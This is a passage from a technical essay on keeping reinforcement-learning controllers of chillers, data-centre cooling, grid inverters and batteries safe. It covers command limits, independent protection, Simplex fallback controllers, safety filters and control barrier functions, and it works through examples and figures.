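4. **Choose.** Usually the agent took the candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar allowance for uncertainty. In 5% of cases it explored, favouring candidates that looked promising but on which the networks disagreed.

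The third step makes the agent pessimistic about commands with uncertain effects. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F and the average prediction for a candidate is 44.5°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, the sum of the two is 44.8°F and the candidate passes. If it is 0.8°F, the sum is 45.3°F and the agent discards the candidate. But networks trained on similar data can all make the same mistake, so close agreement does not prove that a prediction is right.

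### Learning on the plant itself

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of either plant and less than a year of records from the conventional program. These records were poor training data because the program had given many of the same commands throughout. The networks therefore learned to predict energy use from the other measurements, without using the commands. Their predictions fitted the records well, but an agent could not use them to choose between commands.

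To find such faults, the team wrote tests based on engineers' knowledge and the plant's records. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a low cooling load and less at a high load, so a network that predicted no difference failed. The team then gave each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it. It also trained the networks only on data from the agent's own time in control, although the conventional program had produced about ten times as much. The agent's data was more useful because it covered a much wider variety of commands.

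The plant produced only about 300 examples a day, and the team retrained the networks daily. The limits kept the consequences of a poor choice small. Luo and colleagues write that small violations of the state constraints were acceptable.

To measure the savings, the team let the agent and the conventional program control the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. It excluded the first two hours after each switch, when the previous controller could still affect the results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This was a fair comparison because Trane's engineers had tuned the conventional program before the trials. The savings were larger in cool weather and at low loads. Luo and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent has fewer choices when the plant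 is near full capacity.

The agent achieved some of its savings by often running the cooling towers harder than the conventional program did. This used more energy at the towers, but the colder water they produced saved even more at the chillers. The trials don't show how much more energy the agent could have saved without the limits, or how much each of the other measures contributed. Because the weather kept changing and the team had only three months, it could not test versions of the agent with individual parts removed.

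### When the limits are wrong

The agent broke the state constraints about as often as the conventional program. Some of these violations occurred because the constraints were too tight for either controller to satisfy. Building managers could easily recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance and in mathematical form. One temperature limit depended on six other quantities, some of which changed over time.

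Sometimes the constraints contradicted one another and left the agent with no permitted command. Control then went back to the conventional program while the team and Trane worked out which constraints conflicted. The team also noticed that the conventional program sometimes used settings the agent would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them, so the team and Trane relaxed those constraints.

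Engineers noticed these errors because the agent stopped or performed worse than it should. A missing constraint is harder to discover because the agent runs normally without it, and engineers may not notice until the agent gives a harmful command.

Even when an agent's commands stay within their limits, the plant may not, because the result also depends on the equipment that carries them out. In one case, the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe. When the agent set the chiller to 45°F, the main sensor showed 43°F. The agent learned to set it to 47°F, which kept the supply at its 45°F limit and avoided wasting energy. If the chiller's sensor had instead read 2°F too low, a permitted setting of 45°F would have produced water at 47°F, above the limit.

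### Limits on the form of the policy

Engineers can also restrict how the agent's commands respond to measurements. Researchers have proved that a simple restriction of this kind keeps the system stable when the agent controls voltage on a feeder, the line that carries power from a substation to its customers.

Solar panels and batteries connect to the feeder through inverters, electronic devices that can supply or absorb reactive power very quickly. Supplying it raises the voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Most feeders have no fast communication, so each inverter has to respond only to the voltage it measures locally. If it responds too strongly, it overshoots in one direction and then the other, and the voltage swings further each time.

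The proofs use a linear approximation of the feeder that leaves out the power lost in the wires:

v = Rp + Xq + v₀

Here v lists the voltages along the feeder, p is the active power flowing in at each point, q is the reactive power, and v₀ is the voltage at the substation. The matrices R and X describe the wires. The agent controls only q.

With a single inverter, X is just a positive number. Let e be the voltage error, and let u(e) be the amount by which the inverter reduces its reactive power in response. If demand and sunshine stay the same, the error at the next step is

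eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − X·u(eₜ)

Suppose the rule u satisfies two conditions. It does nothing when the error is zero, and its slope is always above 0 and below 2/X. Then u(e) equals s·e for some number s between 0 and 2/X, so

eₜ₊₁ = (1 − Xs)·eₜ

Since Xs is between 0 and 2, the factor in brackets is between −1 and 1, so the error shrinks at every step. If X is 0.5, for example, the slope has to stay below 4. A slope of 1 reduces an error of 4% to 2% and then 1%. A slope of 3 overshoots, but the error still shrinks, from 4% to −2% to 1%. With a slope of 5, the error grows from 4% to −6% to 9%.

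The argument holds for every rule that meets the two conditions, including a nonlinear one learned by a neural network. Training can therefore search among these rules for the best one, and even a rule that performs poorly will be stable.

With several inverters, each one also changes its neighbours' voltages, and their corrections can add up. Cui, Li and Zhang (2021), in *Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control*, give each inverter i its own maximum slope kᵢ. They prove that small errors die away as long as

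diag(k₁, k₂, …) ≺ 2X⁻¹

This is the matrix version of "slope below 2/X". The symbol ≺ means that the right side minus the left side is positive definite, which for ordinary numbers means positive.

Cui and colleagues build the conditions into the neural network. Its output is a line made of straight segments, and the slope of each segment is a sum of some of the network's weights. The software keeps these sums between 0 and kᵢ, so training cannot produce a rule that breaks the conditions. On a simulated feeder with 33 connection points, a network trained without the conditions made the voltage swing violently. The restricted network was stable, and its average cost was 18% lower than that of the best straight-line rule.

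To set the maximum slopes, engineers need to know X, which they can estimate from smart-meter data. Shi, Qu and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control*, proved that inverters that adjust continuously don't need a maximum slope at all. In their set-up, u is the speed at which each inverter reduces its reactive power. It is zero while the voltage is within its permitted band, and outside the band it increases with the voltage. The voltages then change at the rate dv/dt = −Xu. The proof uses a quantity that measures how strongly the inverters are still correcting:

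V = ½ uᵀXu

Because X is positive definite, V is positive until every inverter has stopped. If sᵢ is the slope of inverter i's rule at its present voltage, V changes at the rate

dV/dt = −( s₁(dv₁/dt)² + s₂(dv₂/dt)² + … )

No slope is negative, so V can never rise. Shi and colleagues show that the voltages must then return to their permitted bands. The engineer needs to know only that X is positive definite, which is true of any branching feeder with ordinary wires, so there is no need to measure X.

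Real inverters adjust in small steps, which makes the maximum slope matter again. *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Real-Time Voltage Control* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) shows that the longer the time between steps, the gentler the response has to be. In 500 simulated disturbances on a feeder with 123 connection points, the paper's controller brought the voltages back within limits every time, while an ordinary learned controller failed in about 63% of cases.

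The restriction rules out some fast responses. In a more detailed three-phase model of the same feeder, the restricted controller took 12.7 steps on average to restore the voltage. The ordinary one took 6.1 steps when it succeeded, although it may have succeeded mainly in the easier cases. Feng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and flexibility. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) loosens the restriction for inverters that can communicate, by placing a condition on the group instead of on each inverter. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (2022) applies a similar condition to grid frequency.

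Under these guarantees, the voltage can still leave its band, but it will return if demand and solar output stay constant while the inverters respond and the inverters never run out of reactive power. Feng and colleagues also point out that their guarantee covers only the places on the feeder that have a controller, so a house between two inverters could still have the wrong voltage.

### When permitted commands add up to a forbidden state

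The main objection to limiting commands is that a series of harmless steps can still end in a harmful state. The 100-kilowatt battery on the solar street never exceeds its rating, but if it holds 400 kilowatt-hours, an agent can empty it in four hours of permitted commands, leaving none of the energy needed to hold up the street's voltage in the evening.

How serious this is depends on what the plant does by itself. Let d be the distance of some measurement from its normal value, and suppose that it changes according to

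dₜ₊₁ = a·dₜ + cₜ + wₜ

where c is the effect of the agent's command and w is the effect of the weather and other disturbances. If a is 0.9, a tenth of any deviation disappears at each step. Say the agent can move the temperature by at most 0.5 degrees per step, and the weather by at most 0.1. Starting from normal, the deviation can never exceed

(0.5 + 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 6 degrees

even if the agent pushes in the same direction forever. If the equipment can stand 8 degrees, no series of permitted commands will damage it. If it can stand only 5, the engineer can reduce the agent's influence to 0.4 degrees per step. For a plant like this, limits on single commands are a full answer to the objection, provided that the engineer has not overestimated how quickly deviations fade.

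For the battery's charge, a is close to 1. The battery does not drift back to half full, so the effects of the commands add up, limited only by the battery's size. For a vertically unstable plasma, a is greater than 1. A small deviation grows without any command, and limits on the coil voltages can take away the force needed to push the plasma back. In the failed DIII-D experiment, the agent needed to reduce the beam power further when it was already at the minimum.

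Some commands also restrict later choices. In the cooling trials, a chiller could not switch on and off more than once every two hours, to protect it from wear. The agent was allowed to switch a chiller off, but if the building then warmed up, it could not quickly turn the chiller back on. Its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, which was too short to account for this. Luo and colleagues therefore used fixed rules, based on expert advice and past data, instead of the networks to set the number of chillers. They also kept the agent from choosing the order in which chillers start, because that order affects wear over weeks.

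The voltage rules avoid the problem in another way, since their proofs cover the whole series of commands. Those proofs depend on a simple equation describing the plant well. For more complicated plants, engineers can let the permitted commands vary with the state, for example by forbidding the battery to discharge once it is down to its evening reserve. The aim is to keep the plant inside an invariant safe set, a set of states from which some permitted command always keeps it inside. Simple arithmetic is enough to find such a set for a battery, but a large grid requires a model that predicts how power flows respond to each command and each possible failure.

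## Third position: keep independent protection and a fallback controller

When limits on commands cannot rule out a harmful state, engineers can add equipment that monitors the plant and intervenes when something goes wrong. This practice is much older than neural network control. Nobody can test a complicated controller in every situation it will encounter, so on this view a device simple enough to test thoroughly should have final control. The overspeed trip on a steam turbine, for example, closes the steam valves when the shaft turns too fast. It uses one measurement, one threshold and one action, and it works the same way whether a person, a conventional program or a learned policy runs the turbine.

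Engineers then have much less to prove. The policy can be a neural network that nobody fully understands, and its developers can retrain it every night, as long as the protection works and acts in time. *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026) reports a similar view from Mark Robens of Siemens Energy, which sells power-plant controls.

### Interlocks, relays and load shedding

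An interlock blocks a command or stops a machine unless some condition holds. Many chillers have a switch that detects whether water is flowing through them, because standing water could freeze and burst the tubes. If the flow stops, the switch cuts off the compressor, and the agent cannot restart it until water is flowing again.

A protection relay measures the current or voltage on a piece of grid equipment and opens a circuit breaker when the readings indicate a fault. Overcurrent relays usually act faster the larger the current. One standard curve sets the delay in seconds at

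t = k · 0.14 ÷ ( (I/I₀)^0.02 − 1 )

where I is the current, I₀ is the threshold and k is a setting that engineers choose. With k at 0.1, the relay trips after about 1 second at twice the threshold and after 0.3 seconds at ten times the threshold. Engineers give relays further from a likely fault a longer delay, so that the nearest one acts first and disconnects as little as possible.

Under-frequency load shedding protects the whole grid from a shortage of generation. Relays in substations measure the frequency and disconnect groups of customers in steps as it falls. In continental Europe the steps begin at 49 cycles per second and continue down to 48. During the 2006 blackout, these relays cut off millions of households and stopped the frequency from falling further in the western part of the grid.

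These devices work from local measurements, without a forecast or a link to the control room. This makes them fast and dependable, but a relay that correctly disconnects an overloaded line can still spread a disturbance by pushing power onto other lines.

### What independence requires

Protection is independent of the agent only if no single fault can disable both. Suppose the agent makes one dangerous error a year, and the protection fails to respond once in 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are unrelated, harm occurs about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose 5% of the agent's errors come from a faulty sensor that the protection also uses. The protection misses all of those errors, so harm occurs about once in 20 years.

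The protection therefore needs its own sensors, processor and power supply. A protective device that used the miscalibrated chiller sensor from the DeepMind and Trane trials, for example, would have had the same 2°F error. The agent must have no way to change the protection's thresholds, and the protection has to act directly on the equipment, after the point where the agent's commands arrive.

Even fully separate protection becomes less effective if the agent relies on it. An agent that saves energy by running close to a limit may cross the threshold far more often than a cautious operator would. If it does so once a week, the same protection fails about once in 19 years, even with no shared faults. Engineers can reduce this risk by counting every trip as a failure of the agent and penalizing it in the reward.

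The protection must also stay simple. Wassyng and Maibaum (2012) write that, on anecdotal evidence, systems that solve complex problems are extremely difficult to make dependable. If engineers keep adding functions to a protective device, it becomes as hard to test as the controller it guards against.

### The Simplex architecture

Interlocks and relays mostly stop or disconnect equipment. If the plant has to keep running, another controller must take over. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described a general design for this, called Simplex, in a 2001 paper. It combines a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers trust. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

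*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but proved correct, and the other is fast but unverified. The system lets the fast program rearrange the items but not change them, then checks that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the result is wrong or late, the system uses the slow program instead, so the output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

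A control command is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right one. Sha's solution is to reject any command that might leave the plant in a state the simple controller could not recover from, and to allow all others.

For example, let x be a deviation that grows by 20% per step on its own, and let u be the command, which can push by at most 1 unit in either direction:

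xₜ₊₁ = 1.2·xₜ + uₜ

Damage begins when x reaches 10. The simple controller pushes back as hard as necessary, up to the full unit. The deviation grows by 0.2x per step, so the controller can reduce it only if 0.2x is less than 1, which means x must be below 5. The switching rule therefore allows the agent's command only if the next value of x is between −5 and 5.

Suppose x is 4. If the agent commands 0, the rule allows it and x rises to 4.8. If the agent commands +1, x would rise to 5.8, so the system rejects the command and the simple controller brings x down to 3.8. Had the system allowed the command, x would have passed 10 after eleven more steps, even if the controller had pushed back at full strength from then on. The point of no return can be far from the point of damage, so an alarm set just below 10 would sound too late to keep x below 10.

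The states between −5 and 5 form an invariant safe set. Engineers must calculate this set for the simple controller. This is usually much easier than analysing the learned policy, but they still need to know how the plant responds. For instance, if disturbances can add 0.1 per step, the boundary moves from 5 to 4.5.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses the older, well-understood control laws of the Boeing 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle. Sha lists three properties engineers must verify in such a system: faults in the normal controller's software cannot corrupt the secondary controller or the switch between them, the secondary controller runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers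 have assumed.

Developers could instead write several different complex controllers and compare their outputs. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's lecture slides on Sha's 2001 paper, notes that dividing the development effort this way can raise or lower reliability. A simple, reliable core matters more than the number of different versions.

### Google's data-centre cooling system

Google built a fallback of this kind into the system that cools its data centres. At first, the system made recommendations, which operators checked and carried out. Evans and Gao (2016), in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*, describe neural networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group predicted power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure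 over the next hour, to keep the recommendations within operating limits.

In a test at a working data centre, the recommendations reduced the energy used for cooling by 40%. They reduced the PUE overhead, which also includes electrical losses and other non-cooling inefficiencies, by 15%.

By August 2018, the system was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, report that the operators had learned some useful practices from the recommendations, such as spreading the load across more equipment. But carrying them out took too much effort and supervision, so the operators asked whether the system could make the same savings by itself. In the new version, software in the cloud reads the sensors every five minutes, predicts the results of possible actions and sends its choice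 to the data centre. Eight mechanisms protect the plant:

| Mechanism | What it does |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty estimation | The agent discards actions in which it has low confidence |
| Two-layer verification | The cloud software checks each action against the operators' limits, and the local control system checks it again against its own |
| Constant communication | The cloud software and the equipment on site stay in contact |
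| Continuous monitoring | Software watches for violations of the safety limits |
| Automatic failover | After a violation, the system moves to a neutral state |
| Smooth transfer | The handover avoids sudden changes to the plant |
| Rules and heuristics | A conventional program runs the plant whenever AI control ends |
| Human override | Operators can end AI control at any time, and their commands take priority |

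The uncertainty estimate comes from the agent itself, so it offers little protection when the agent is confident and wrong. The local check is more independent because it runs at the data centre with its own limits. Unlike Sha's rule, the automatic failover responds to a violation that has already happened. That is acceptable only if the limits leave enough room for the conventional program to recover. Gamble and Gao don't give the limits or the number of failovers, so outsiders cannot judge how often the plant needed this protection.

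Google also limited the agent to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Over nine months, energy savings per ton of cooling (a unit of cooling power) rose from 12% to around 30%, compared with performance before AI control. Training data increased about sevenfold over roughly the same period. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to the added data, but they had no control group, so other changes may have contributed.

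These savings are not comparable with the 40% from 2016. The earlier figure is the reduction in total cooling energy during a test at one site, while the later one compares efficiency at several sites with each site's past performance. The difference between the figures therefore doesn't show how much direct control or the narrow range reduced the savings.

Sources disagree about whether the system used reinforcement learning. Su and colleagues list it as a real-world example. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it unless a public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control. The best evidence comes from Luo and colleagues at DeepMind, Google and Trane, who write that the reinforcement learning algorithm in their cooling trials was similar to the one in Google's data centres. The protection would work the same way for either kind of controller.

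It is unclear whether the system still runs. *Data Centre Magazine* (2026) describes it as deployed across Google's data centres worldwide but gives only the 2016 results. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* reports an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025 without mentioning the system. *AI's Potential for the Planet (and Beyond)*, a Google paper by Vahdat, Gomes and colleagues (2026), does not mention it in its discussion of efficiency and cooling. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark, but warns that published savings may be a poor guide to what other operators can achieve.

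In the trials by Luo and colleagues, the conventional program was in charge by default, and the agent's commands took effect only after an operator turned a switch. Control returned automatically to the conventional program if the agent broke a constraint by more than a tolerable amount or failed to produce a command. The developers and Trane could also switch the agent off by hand. The agent then stayed off until Trane turned it back on, so a faulty agent could not take over again before anyone had looked at the problem.

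### The fallback has to act in time

A fallback controller is useful only if it takes over before the plant is beyond help. The condition is

t_detect + t_switch + t_recover < t_harm

All the times start when the fault first becomes detectable. Detection ends when the protection recognises the fault, switching ends when the fallback is in control, and recovery ends when the fallback's commands have stopped the deviation from growing. The time to harm is how long the fault would take, without intervention, to damage the plant or push it beyond recovery.

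Consider a data hall whose servers give off 1 megawatt of heat. If cooling falls short by P watts, the temperature rises at the rate

dT/dt = P/C

where C is the heat needed to warm the hall and its contents by one degree. Suppose C is 120 megajoules per °C, the alarm sounds at 27°C, and the servers are at risk above 32°C. If the agent leaves the cooling 200 kilowatts short, the hall warms by 0.1°C a minute and takes 50 minutes to cover the 5 degrees. If the agent turns off all the cooling, the hall warms by 0.5°C a minute and takes only 10.

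A vertically unstable plasma behaves differently, because its movement feeds on itself. A displacement z₀ grows as z = z₀·e^(γt), where γ is the growth rate. The time it takes to grow from a detectable size z₀ to the largest displacement z₁ that the coils can still reverse is

t_harm = (1/γ) · ln(z₁/z₀)

With a growth rate of 1,000 per second, a detectable displacement of 1 centimetre and a largest reversible one of 4 centimetres, this gives ln 4 ÷ 1,000, or about 1.4 milliseconds. The table compares these cases, using illustrative times for the equipment:

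| Case | Detect | Switch | Recover | Total | Time to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, 200 kW short of cooling | 5 min | 5 min | 15 min | 25 min | 50 min |
| Hall, no cooling | 5 min | 5 min | 15 min | 25 min | 10 min |
| Plasma, fallback already running | 0.2 ms | 0.1 ms | 0.5 ms | 0.8 ms | 1.4 ms |
| Plasma, fallback has to start up | 0.2 ms | 1.1 ms | 0.5 ms | 1.8 ms | 1.4 ms |

In the hall with no cooling, faster detection would not be enough, because restarting the chillers and getting cold water to the servers takes 15 minutes by itself. A limit on commands that always leaves enough chillers on to keep the shortfall below 300 kilowatts would raise the time to harm to at least 33 minutes, which is long enough for the fallback to act. A tank of cold water that starts cooling within a minute or two would shorten the recovery, but detection and switching would also have to be faster,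 because together they already take the full 10 minutes.

For the plasma, the fallback has to run continuously alongside the agent, with its commands ready. A person would be too slow, since human reactions take around 200 milliseconds. An earlier alarm helps less than it would in the hall. Reducing the detectable displacement from one centimetre to half a centimetre adds only 0.7 milliseconds of warning, and if the threshold is too low, real movement can't be distinguished from sensor noise. For plasmas that grow unstable faster, every part of the sequence has to speed up in proportion.

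False alarms limit how early the protection can act. In a cooling plant, an unnecessary switch to the conventional program wastes some energy, so engineers can set cautious thresholds. An unnecessary trip on a power line removes capacity that the grid may need, which is one reason relays have delays.

### When the plant cannot simply stop

Some physical systems are safe when stopped. Crenshaw applied Simplex to a laboratory where a camera tracked model cars, which sometimes collided because the system misjudged their positions. The improved system stopped any car whose position was too uncertain. But an aircraft in flight cannot stop, so the Boeing 777 needs a second controller that can fly it.

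A power grid cannot simply stop either, because switching it off cuts power to hospitals, water pumps and traffic lights. Restarting it is slow, because most large power stations need outside electricity to start. Operators have to begin with the few that can start alone and reconnect the grid piece by piece, keeping supply and demand in balance throughout. A fail-safe on a grid therefore has to keep most of it running, usually by disconnecting a part.

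Under-frequency load shedding does this within seconds. If generation suddenly falls short by a fraction ΔP, the frequency f initially changes at the rate

df/dt = −f₀·ΔP ÷ (2H)

where f₀ is the nominal frequency and H is the energy stored in the spinning machines, measured in seconds of full output. With f₀ at 50, H at 5 seconds and a shortage of 10%, frequency falls by 0.5 cycles per second every second. If other controls do not respond, it reaches 49 after two seconds and 47.5, where many generators may disconnect to protect themselves, three seconds later. A relay and its breaker that take 0.3 seconds meet the timing condition easily. An agent that acts every five minutes cannot help.

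The grid also needs a fallback for the agent's slower work. A conventional schedule that is always up to date is better than holding the last command until someone takes over, which can be dangerous when demand is changing. On the California evening described earlier, the schedule would already include the increase needed from other sources, which is 13,000 megawatts in three hours, or about 72 megawatts a minute. If the agent that schedules those sources failed and their output stayed fixed, 1,500 megawatts of automatic reserves would last about 21 minutes. Detection, switching and recovery would all have to fit into that time.

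The fallback also has to start from whatever state the agent has left the grid in. If the agent has rearranged several substations to relieve an overload, the conventional program or the operators must be able to run the grid in that layout or return it safely to one they know. The Boeing 777's normal controller should stay within the range of its secondary one for the same reason. Limiting the grid agent to layouts that the fallback can handle, however, rules out some of the agent's most useful solutions.

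An agent can weaken load shedding, the last line of defence, without controlling the relays that carry it out. Suppose one step of load shedding should remove 100 megawatts, including 30 megawatts of car charging. If a load-management agent has already paused the charging to relieve a line, the relays will remove only 70 megawatts, and frequency may keep falling until it triggers the next step. Engineers have to measure how much load the relays can still shed as the agent changes demand, and connect more customers to the relays when that amount is too small.

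## Fourth position: check or prove every decision against a model

Engineers who take the fourth position want to stop a harmful command before it reaches the plant, whereas a relay acts once the plant has crossed a limit. Software uses a model to predict the result of each command and lets the command through only if the plant would stay within its limits. Sha's rule for switching to the simple controller works this way. Some researchers want to go further and prove, before the agent goes into service, that its policy will never give a harmful command.

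A check against a model can be less restrictive than a fixed limit. A fixed cap on vehicle charging must be low enough for the busiest hour of the year, while a check can allow far more charging on a quiet night. But the protection is only as good as the model's predictions.

### Masking, replacement and projection

The module that checks each decision is called a safety filter, or shield. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) reviews 47 studies of filters that aim to prevent every violation during and after training. It describes the check as a function φ(s, a), which is 1 if the software has verified that action a is safe in state s, and 0 otherwise. The function may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

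A filter can use the result in three ways:

- **Masking.** The filter removes every action it has not verified, and the agent chooses from the rest.
- **Replacement.** The agent chooses freely. If its action fails the check, the filter substitutes a safe one, either at random or from a fixed fallback controller.
- **Projection.** The filter substitutes the safe action closest to the one the agent chose.

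For example, suppose a transformer can carry 1,000 kilowatts and already supplies 700 kilowatts to homes and shops. The agent asks for 450 kilowatts of vehicle charging, which would bring the total to 1,150. A projection filter looks for the charging power u that solves

minimise |u − 450| subject to 700 + u ≤ 1,000

The answer is 300 kilowatts, which leaves the transformer exactly full. If the homes and shops then use 50 kilowatts more than expected, it carries 1,050 kilowatts, an overload of 5%. An engineer who expects forecast errors of this size can add a margin:

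minimise |u − 450| subject to 700 + 50 + u ≤ 1,000

The filter now allows 250 kilowatts, and the unexpected demand just fits. If that demand never comes, 50 kilowatts of capacity go unused. The three methods treat the same request differently:

| Method | Charging without a margin | Charging with a 50 kW margin |
|---|---|---|
| Masking, with a menu in steps of 100 kW | Agent chooses 0, 100, 200 or 300 kW | Agent chooses 0, 100 or 200 kW |
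| Replacement by a random safe action | Anything from 0 to 300 kW | Anything from 0 to 250 kW |
| Replacement by a fallback that stops charging | 0 kW | 0 kW |
| Projection | 300 kW | 250 kW |

With more than one command, the engineer has to decide what "closest" means. Suppose the requested power for two car parks is 300 and 150 kilowatts, but only 300 kilowatts are available in total. Minimizing the usual straight-line distance cuts 75 kilowatts from each, so the first car park loses a quarter of its requested power and the second loses half. Switching actions on a grid may have no sensible measure of distance, in which case engineers have to use masking or replacement.

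Masking needs the most computation, because the filter has to check many actions at every step to give the agent a real choice. Replacement needs only one check and one action known to be safe, so it suits fast plants. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that methods using random or fixed replacements don't account for how the substitute affects later performance. Their filter simulates the safe actions and favours those with better long-run results.

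Krasowski and colleagues compared the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone. All three kept the system safe throughout. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and agents did better when they lost some reward each time the filter intervened. It is unclear whether the same ranking holds for power grids. The survey's six power-system studies all used simulators.

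Without a penalty for interventions, an agent can come to depend on the filter to catch its unsafe requests. Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2024) measured this dependence in *CommonPower*, using a tool that builds filters automatically. The user assembles a grid from standard parts such as batteries and solar panels, each with its own equations. The tool combines the equations into a model and uses it to check commands against the highest and lowest values in the forecast.

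In the experiment, an agent made hourly decisions for a household battery. After training with a projection filter and no penalty, it needed an average of 2.3 corrections a week. When training included a fixed penalty for each correction, it needed 0.08 a week, but the electricity bill was somewhat higher. The forecasts were perfect, so the experiment did not test how well the filter works when forecasts are wrong.

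### Why a one-step check is not enough

The transformer check works because an overload depends only on the present demand and the present command, but many limits depend on a series of commands. Suppose a battery holds up to 100 kilowatt-hours, charges at up to 20 kilowatts, and must contain 80 kilowatt-hours in two hours. An agent asks to sell energy, which would bring the charge down to 30 kilowatt-hours. A filter that looks one step ahead would allow the sale, since 30 lies between 0 and 100. But two hours of charging at full power can add only 40 kilowatt-hours, so after the sale the battery can reach at most 70 and will unavoidably miss the requirement.

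The filter can avoid this by calculating backwards from the deadline. At the deadline, the battery must hold 80 kilowatt-hours. Half an hour earlier it needs at least 70, because it can still add 10. It needs 60 an hour before the deadline and 40 two hours before, so the filter should refuse any sale that would take the charge below 40 at that point.

The same calculation works for other plants. Let S_T be the set of states that meet the requirement at the deadline T. For each earlier step,

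Sₜ = { states within the limits from which some permitted command leads into Sₜ₊₁ }

Eichelbeck, Markgraf and Althoff (2022), in *Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning*, applied this to a simulated house with solar panels and two batteries. They required the house to always be able to run for an hour if its grid connection failed. Their software worked backwards through 60 one-minute steps, using the pessimistic end of the forecasts, to find how much charge the batteries needed at that moment. A projection filter then kept the charge above this level.

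Over 50 simulated days, the filtered agent kept the full reserve, apart from negligible rounding errors in the software. For comparison, the team trained another agent with a penalty for falling short of the reserve and a filter that enforced only the ordinary battery limits. That agent never broke the ordinary limits but fell short of the reserve by up to 0.67 kilowatt-hours. The full check took at most 0.23 seconds, fast enough for decisions made once a minute.

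A filter needs a model, and the main advantage of model-free learning is not needing one. Eichelbeck and colleagues argue that the filter's model can be much simpler than the plant, as long as it allows for everything the plant might do. Theirs leaves out reactive power and losses in the wires. The agent can still learn the finer details that affect cost, because an error there does not put the reserve at risk.

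### Invariant safe sets

Most limits have no deadline. A line must not overheat today, tomorrow or next year, so the filter needs an invariant safe set, in which the plant can remain indefinitely. If the plant moves from state x to f(x, u, w) under command u and disturbance w, a set S is invariant when

for every x in S, some permitted u keeps f(x, u, w) in S for every w in W

W contains all the disturbances the engineer has allowed for. If disturbances can be of any size, no such guarantee is possible. When the condition holds, a filter only has to check one step ahead, because every state in S has a safe way to continue.

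To find the largest such set, engineers can start with all the states within the limits and remove those that have no safe command. Removing these may leave other states without a safe command, so the software repeats the process until every remaining state has one. *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses this method for an aircraft's height, speed and flight angle, after dividing their possible values into a finite number of cells.

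The unstable deviation from the previous section shows how the set shrinks. It grows by 20% per step, the command can push it back by 1 unit, and damage begins at 10. A state stays in the set after the first round if a full push keeps the next deviation within 10 (1.2x − 1 ≤ 10), which removes deviations above 9.17. In the second round, the next deviation must stay within 9.17, which lowers the boundary to 8.47. Later rounds lower it to 7.89 and 7.41, and it approaches 5, the same boundary as in Sha's switching rule.

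The method becomes impractical as the number of measurements grows. A plant described by two measurements, each divided into 100 values, has 10,000 cells. With ten measurements it has 10²⁰, far too many to check one by one, and a power grid has thousands of measurements. Engineers who want exact sets therefore work with small systems or very simple models.

Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control*, tested the idea on a laboratory rig with a single axis of motion. Before training, they used a mathematical model of the rig to calculate the set of all combinations of state and command from which the rig could continue without breaking a limit. They count a state as unsafe if it breaks a limit or if no later command can prevent a violation. During training, a filter projected each of the agent's commands onto this set. Calculating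 the set in advance matters for fast machines, because planning ahead at every step often takes too long.

The agent explored successfully on the rig, and its training converged to a stable policy. This is more convincing than a simulated test because the real machine could differ from the model. But a rig with one moving axis is about the easiest case for this method, and the test gives little evidence of how it would perform on plants whose safe sets nobody can calculate.

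Engineers can also use invariant sets to design the actions available to the agent. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (2026), each action switches the aircraft to a different feedback controller. All of these controllers keep its tracking errors inside the same safe set, so the agent can switch between them in any order without a filter. This answers the main objection to limited action sets, that permitted commands can together lead to a forbidden state, but only for systems where someone can find suitable controllers.

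### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function describes a safe set with a formula, so the software does not need to list the states. The engineer chooses a function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number. Well inside the set, h is large and the plant may move quickly towards the boundary. Near the boundary, the permitted speed falls towards zero. Even if the plant always moves as fast as the rule allows, h shrinks as e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

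Take the data hall from the previous section, where the servers give off 1,000 kilowatts of heat and are at risk above 32°C. A natural choice is h = 32 − T, where T is the temperature. With α at 0.1 per minute and the hall's heat capacity of 120 megajoules per °C, the rule becomes

cooling ≥ 1,000 − 200·(32 − T) kilowatts

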